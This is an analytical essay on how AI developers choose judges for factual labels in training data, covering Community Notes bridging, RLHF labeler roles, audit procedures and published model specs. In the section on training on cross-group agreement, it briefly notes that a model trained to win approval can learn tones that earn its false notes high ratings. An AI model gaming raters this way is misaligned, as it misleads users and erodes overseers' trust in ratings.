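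Like GopherCite's labelers, they may also check only whether a source supports a claim. In the Los Angeles case, another of X's AI tools drafted a note confirming that news sites had shown a batch with no votes for Pratt. The screenshot was genuine, but people drew a false conclusion from it. The tool later corrected the note.

### Why the other side's approval is worth more

Goldman's ratios show what the bridging rule adds to a majority vote. Suppose a note makes a claim that pleases the left. Left-leaning raters as a group approve 90% of true notes of this kind and 80% of false ones, while right-leaning raters approve 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The left's approval multiplies the odds that the note is true by only 0.9 / 0.8, which raises an even chance to 53%. The right's approval multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the two sides' errors are otherwise independent,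 approval from both raises the probability to 87%.

With the same numbers, both sides approve only 54% of the true notes (0.9 × 0.6), so the rule withholds the other 46%. It also lets through 8% of the false ones. A note that doesn't get approval from both sides may therefore easily be true, especially on a subject where one side strongly wants it to be false.

The calculation catches only errors that follow the political divide. In the earlier example of five labelers, A, B, C and D all believed a myth about children's medicines and only E knew it was false. If A and B lean left and C and D lean right, the myth has support from both sides. The formula would give the myth a factor near zero and a high intercept, and would treat E's objection as noise. People who disagree about taxes can easily share a mistaken belief about paracetamol, so their political differences are no reason to trust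 them when they agree about the dose.

A more elaborate formula could look for other divisions among raters, such as between people who know some pharmacology and people who don't. But a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so a formula with extra dimensions may fit chance patterns instead of real ones, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. They propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, best match the estimated quality of the notes. This method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the existing one. But they had no answer key for real notes, so they judged accuracy by consistency among the ratings. A rater like E, who contradicts everyone else for good reason, would lose influence under this method, as she did under Dawid and Skene's.

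Raters on the same side aren't entirely independent, either. A contributor's standing rises when her rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). This may discourage careless ratings, but it also gives her a reason to guess what others will accept. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small group of very active, unusually polarised users submits a disproportionate share of the ratings, and that changing who rates can change which notes appear.

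Another weakness is that the formula treats newcomers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes. Goyal and colleagues point out that ratings from apparently neutral people affect a note's score the most, so a partisan with a new account can pass as neutral and gain that extra influence.

### Training a model on cross-group agreement

X already trains AI models on labels of this kind. The Community Writer includes a version of the company's Grok model that X's team trained on what people had found helpful, along with a second model that predicts whether a draft will earn helpful status. The two models work much like the main model and the reward model in InstructGPT, except that approval has to come from people who usually disagree.

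This should make the notes less partisan, and it could do the same for a developer's labels when most of its labelers share one political outlook. If 20 of 25 labelers lean left, the bridging rule stops them from outvoting the other five on a claim that favors the left.

But training a model to win approval can make approval weaker evidence that a note is accurate. If the model learns which tone and sources please both sides, its false notes may earn high ratings almost as often as its true ones. Miller and colleagues describe filters that examine a note's sources, and these may limit the problem. The researchers measure success by how many notes X shows, how many people see them and how few ratings the notes use up, so their figures might not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy.

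Bridging would change very little for the two doses of paracetamol. The choice between 210 and 350 milligrams doesn't split raters along political lines, so both answers would have a factor near zero and the intercept would effectively be an average of the ratings.

The rule also needs far more labels. Before X can show a note, the note effectively needs at least ten ratings from people who have rated enough other notes to reveal their viewpoints. For most of InstructGPT's comparisons, OpenAI collected a label from only one contractor.

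A developer would have to decide how to treat notes on which the two sides don't agree. If it treated them all as wrong, it would teach the model to reject 51 accurate statements about the Los Angeles count. Leaving them unlabeled would avoid that error, but the training data would then have plenty of labels about scams and few about elections. The developer could fill some of those gaps from the county's official results, without either side's approval.

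## How an AI developer can divide authority over factual claims

County records settled the rumour about Los Angeles without a vote, but most claims in training data have no official count behind them. A developer has to choose a judge for each kind of claim, and it has very different ones to choose from:

| Case | Who judges | What they decide | What can reveal an error | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
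| InstructGPT | Contractors | Which answer is better | Disagreement with other rankings | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| GopherCite | Non-expert labelers | Whether a quotation supports an answer | Rereading the quotation | Nobody outside DeepMind |
| Pooled labels | A majority or a formula | Which label is most probable | Known-answer checks | Usually nobody |
| DeepFact | Specialists | Whether the evidence supports a claim | Planted errors | AI agents with new evidence |
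| NewsBench | Specialists, then a senior expert | Whether evidence clearly contradicts a claim | Disagreement and senior review | Experts on the panel |
| Wikipedia | Any editor | Whether a reliable source contains a claim | A better source | Anyone |
| PolitiFact | Reporters and editors | Whether a public statement is accurate in context | The sources it lists | Any reader, though PolitiFact decides |
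| Community Notes | Volunteers who usually disagree | Whether a note is helpful | Outside records | Other raters, for two weeks |

Few of these people judge whether a claim is true. Outsiders can appeal only when they can see the claims, which they can't do for most of the private data that laboratories train on.

### Three reasons to follow a labeler

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why a developer should ever defer to a labeler who disagrees with its staff. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that produced InstructGPT.) Coyne finds three models of the labeler's role in the research literature and notes that researchers usually don't defend them explicitly.

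Under the extension model, the labeler stands in for staff who don't have time to judge every answer. Her job is to choose what they would have chosen, so they can overrule her whenever they think she got it wrong. Under the evidence model, she may know something the staff don't, so it would be irrational for them to ignore her. Her judgment can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive.

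Under the authority model, a labeler belongs to a group that represents the public, and the group's decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not the decision is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A labeler has no such authority on her own. The group must be random or representative, and the developer must have agreed to follow its decisions.

The choice of model affects how a developer should run the whole process:

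| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who judge as the staff would | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or people who know the community | A random, representative sample |
| Instructions | Ask what fits company policy | Ask what is true, given what the labeler knows | Ask what most people would think | Ask what the system should be able to do |
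| Validation | Agreement with the staff's labels or among labelers | Agreement among labelers | Neither kind of agreement | Neither kind of agreement |
| Aggregation | Usually one verdict | Usually one verdict | The share who gave each answer | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI said it was training the model towards its own researchers' preferences. The juries that Gordon and colleagues designed fall under authority. Anthropic's early use of crowd workers comes closest to evidence, because the company mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

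Developers can go wrong by mixing the models. If a company recruits a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with its staff, it destroys the independence that gave the panel its authority. Vague instructions also cause problems, because a labeler told only to make sure answers are truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, her own judgment or community standards. Different labelers will then apply different standards, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why they often agree so little. Coyne also warns of something like "responsibility laundering", where a company says publicly that it deferred to experts or the public but kept control of the result.

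Coyne recommends splitting labeling into separate questions and building a process for each. This would have helped InstructGPT, whose reward model gave each response a single score, so helpfulness could make up for a falsehood. Splitting the questions doesn't settle how much weight each should get when the answers conflict. Coyne admits this but replies that any single score already contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

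Coyne's recommendations on validation and aggregation need some changes for factual claims. Coyne treats gold labels written by the developer's staff as a sign of extension, which is fair if the labels record the staff's opinions. But when the staff copy an answer from a drug reference, a labeler who fails the check has contradicted the reference. The evidence model needs such checks because agreement among labelers can't expose a myth that most of them believe. A developer using this model also shouldn't discard the minority's labels. Coyne defends a single verdict with Condorcet's reasoning, which fails when people share a mistake, and the one dissenting label may be the only sign of that mistake.

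### Who knows more about the dose

Coyne gives a medicine dose as an example of a factual claim, and argues that the evidence model fits it because the answer is objective and developers have "no epistemic advantage over annotators".

This is mostly right about pharmacology, and Coyne makes an exception for staff with special expertise. But if the labelers don't know the dose either and judge answers by how fluent they sound, the staff have no reason to defer to them. Coyne accepts this when advising on how to select labelers, favouring people with expertise and allowing the developer to exclude the rest.

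Unlike any single labeler, the developer can see everyone's labels, mix in questions whose answers it already knows, pay for a second search and buy the drug reference. Suppose the reference is right 99% of the time and a staff member copying from it makes a mistake once in 50 entries. She will be right about 97% of the time without knowing any medicine, and few pharmacists working from memory would do better across thousands of drugs. So although the developer may know little about paracetamol, it is unusually well placed to find out who is reliable on the subject.

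### Who decides what a model says about an election

Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the winner is a matter of fact. But a refusal affects how a democracy works, so Coyne would ask representatives of the public to make a binding decision on whether the model should answer.

The worry behind using a panel is reasonable, because without some outside check, a few employees decide what a very large number of people hear about politics. But a panel that can block an answer also has a good deal of power over the fact. Suppose 30% of a representative panel wrongly believe that the loser of an election won, and all of them vote for the model to refuse to say who won. Another 25% accept the result but vote the same way because they want chatbots to stay out of politics. The model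 then withholds the certified result by a vote of 55% to 45%, even though 70% of the panel know what it was.

Refusing to answer isn't neutral, either. OpenAI adopted this view in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda" from an earlier version.

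Another difficulty is deciding whom the panel should represent. A random sample of Americans has some claim to speak for Americans, but people in Brazil and Germany, who have their own elections, use the same models.

A panel has a much better claim to decide questions that remain open once everyone has the facts. It could decide whether a model should ever recommend a candidate, or how small a risk must be before the model calls it safe. Coyne's general criterion supports this division, because it reserves authority mainly for questions that no independent standard settles. The certified count is an independent standard for an election result.

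### Delegating to a procedure

The evidence for giving one kind of person authority over factual claims is weak. In DeepFact, the same specialists' accuracy on claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 90.9% once AI agents challenged their labels, so the procedure clearly made a large difference.

A procedure is checkable if someone who took no part in it can follow the record from the claim to the label and find the step that went wrong. The record should therefore include the exact question, the sources the rules permitted, the passage the labeler relied on, and the rule for claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

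Suppose someone discovers that a model recommends 350 milligrams for the 14-kilogram child. If the developer stored only which answer the labeler preferred, nobody can tell why she chose it. If the developer also recorded the web page she relied on, a pharmacist can see that she followed it correctly and that the mistake was permitting the website as a source. The developer can then find every other label that relied on that site, whereas dismissing the labeler would have left those labels in place.

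With records, a developer can also estimate how many labels are wrong by rechecking a random sample. If it rechecks 300 labels and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong, because a 1% error rate would produce an error-free sample only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05). At the $7.50 a claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, this would cost $2,250, whether the dataset held ten thousand labels or ten million. The estimate covers only errors that the recheck can detect.

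Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take a similar approach to AI systems that gather and pass on knowledge. They would base trust on demonstrated competence, on whether others can show the system to be wrong, and on good habits of inquiry, with technical records of where information came from. They think people can apply this standard without first deciding whether a machine has justified beliefs, because it depends on whether the machine reliably tracks the truth. The standard also suits human labelers, since a developer can measure how often a pharmacist is right even though it can't inspect her beliefs.

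This approach still requires expertise. Someone has to notice when a reference gives the adult dose or a page describes an injection instead of a syrup, and a pharmacist will do this better than most people. The developer should hire a pharmacist for those steps and test her on them.

A written procedure can also fail. Humanity's Last Exam had published rules and expert reviewers, yet outside audits found many doubtful answers. A developer should measure a procedure's errors before treating it as reliable.

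### Who checks the checkers

Levy argues that applying the tests of expertise can itself take expertise, but some checks don't require a better expert than the last one. The procedure can therefore avoid a fatal regress, even though somebody has to check it and somebody else has to check that person.

Even a novice can test reviewers by planting errors of the kind that DeepFact used, because the answers are already known. Planted errors also help to estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose a developer plants 100 errors, and reviewers find 80 of them along with 40 genuine ones. If genuine errors are just as easy to spot, reviewers found about 80% of those too, so there were about 50 and ten remain. If genuine errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only half, there were 80 and 40 remain. Nobody knows exactly how hard the genuine errors are to spot, so the first estimate is probably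 too optimistic.

Later events, like the eclipse in Goldman's example, can also show who was right. They are a more independent test than an answer key because neither the labeler nor the developer controls them.

An open appeals process can catch some of the errors that nobody thought to test for. A developer could publish a sample of its labels with the evidence for each and accept challenges from anyone who produces a better source. A challenger wouldn't need a degree, because the developer could check the source instead of taking her word. Someone other than the person who made the label should decide the appeal and publish the reasons.

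All three can fail together. Known answers test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, and an entire profession can hold a false belief, as most ulcer specialists did. For many claims, no deciding event ever occurs. Appeals favour people with time and a motive, and they don't work for secret data or for claims that no outsider finds interesting. Marchal and colleagues add a newer risk, that critical human review of AI agents may become obsolete as the agents produce more of our knowledge. If AI systems search for the evidence, write the labels and decide the appeals, a mistake they share could pass through every stage.

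The answer to the regress is only partial. It gives a developer good reason to trust labels about doses and dates, where the checks work, but much less reason to trust labels about causes and distant history. The developer should be more willing to label claims about those subjects "unsettled".

### Four claims and who should judge them

For a question about a law's start date, the official text is the authority, and a careful labeler with no legal training can usually read it. Writing the question takes more care than reading the text, because a British act may leave its start date to a minister's later order, and a European regulation can enter into force years before some of its duties apply. A lawyer should therefore write the question and name the provision and the country in it. The labeler records the passage that gives the date and looks for later amendments. Anyone who finds an amendment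 she missed can get the label changed without a vote.

For a child's dose of medicine, pharmacists should choose the references, the developer should require labelers to use them, and the public should have no role in deciding the number. Labelers can then look up the dose for the drug, its form, and the child's age and weight. The answer key should accept a range. A 14-kilogram three-year-old can have up to 210 milligrams of paracetamol by weight, but British guidance goes by age and gives a three-year-old 180. A key that accepted only 210 would penalise a model for a correct British answer. If two references can't both be right, the claim should go to a pharmacist, who records why one of them is wrong or out of date.

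The effect of a minimum wage rise on jobs is much harder to establish. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with those in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher re-examined the case using payroll records and found a loss. In 2019, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a federal minimum of $15 an hour would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, with a likely range from about zero to 3.7 million. Waiting won't settle such a disagreement, because nobody can observe the same economy at the same time without the rise.

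Whether a particular rise in the minimum wage costs jobs has a factual answer, even if economists can't tell what it is. Coyne's rule for political controversies obscures this, because it treats reasonable disagreement about a fact much as if there were no fact. A representative panel could legitimately decide whether higher pay for many workers is worth the risk that some lose their jobs, but it has no special insight into how many would.

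The developer should instead ask economists from opposing camps to write down what they agree on about how raising the minimum wage affects jobs, including how the effect depends on the size of the rise and on local wages. Their agreement would count for more than a majority vote of economists, just as a Community Note counts for more when both sides approve it. The developer should label the claim "Raising the minimum wage destroys jobs" as "unsettled". Any labeler can check the claim "The Congressional Budget Office estimated a loss of 1.3 million jobs", so it can be labeled "true".

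A theorem with a machine-checked proof needs the least human judgment of the four. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. After that, a poll of mathematicians would add almost no evidence that the proof is correct.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and Lean accepts a proof that a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b. A labeler who translated this as "subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result" would attach a valid proof to a false sentence. A mathematician who knows Lean should compare the two statements and check that the proof doesn't rely on any added axioms.

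### Al Jazeera and the question behind a rating

Three of the four claims depend on someone's choice of sources, and a source's rating depends on what the raters assess. For example, Wikipedia's editors list Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, as generally reliable, while NewsBench's guidelines classify it as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's CGTN and Xinhua.

These verdicts can be consistent because they judge different things. Wikipedia's category depends on an outlet's reputation for checking facts, while NewsBench's flag depends on who controls the outlet. Experts set the flag separately from the type of source, so an outlet can count as both journalistic and state-controlled. A broadcaster could report a flood in Pakistan accurately and still avoid stories that embarrass its government. A developer might therefore accept Al Jazeera's reporting on the flood but look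 for another source on Qatar's treatment of migrant workers.

The developer can do this only if it keeps the two ratings separate. Wilde and colleagues combine source type and state control into one score from 0 to 100, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether an outlet lost points for its owner or for its kind of content. They plan to deduct points when a source is outside its field of competence, which would take the subject of the claim into account but add another factor to the same score.

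State control is also a matter of judgment. The experts' agreement on it (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.93 for the items used to develop the guidelines and 0.69 for a new set. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, so chance may explain part of the drop. Still, a developer that copies a state-control flag into its training process should also copy the reasons for it.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government ask for

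Developers publish far more about how their models should talk about truth than about who decides what is true. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the Spec built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This mostly concerns honesty, and an honest model can still be wrong about a fact such as a drug dose.

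An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed factual accuracy among its basic standards of competence, as OpenAI explained at the time. On contested subjects, it aimed at "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. This is close to Wikipedia's rule of due weight, but without Wikipedia's public list of which sources are reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Both versions describe an aim, and OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

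Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution defines truthfulness as sincerely asserting only what the model believes. On political subjects, Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate and to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies.

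This last instruction gives the model more independence than OpenAI's wording about reliable sources. In the early 1980s, it might have let a model take the bacterial theory of ulcers seriously before most specialists did. It could also let a model reject a correct dose in a national reference. Neither company's document gives labelers a procedure for deciding which factual claims in the training data are true.

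OpenAI and Anthropic have also published tests of political bias. Wilde and colleagues object that OpenAI's test is circular because its criteria came partly from models' own outputs. On their own benchmark, 82.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 74.8% of ChatGPT's passed as neutral. Among failed answers with a clear lean, Claude's leaned left 12.7 times as often as right, and ChatGPT's 15.5 times. An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged neutrality, so the comparison between the two companies isn't entirely independent. Among the four models, ChatGPT had the best record on false claims but ranked third on neutrality, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

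In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards what the order calls ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

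In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The requirement is a condition of selling to the government and doesn't regulate model outputs for other users.

The truth-seeking principle goes further than either company's definition of truthfulness because it requires answers to be correct as well as sincere, so somebody has to know the right answer. The agency that buys the model judges whether the vendor has complied, and it answers to the president who wrote the standard. That hardly matters for a law's start date, since the vendor can point to the official text. In a dispute about the effects of a diversity programme, the vendor would have to argue about the evidence with a customer whose own rules already describe the idea behind the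 programme as a dogma.
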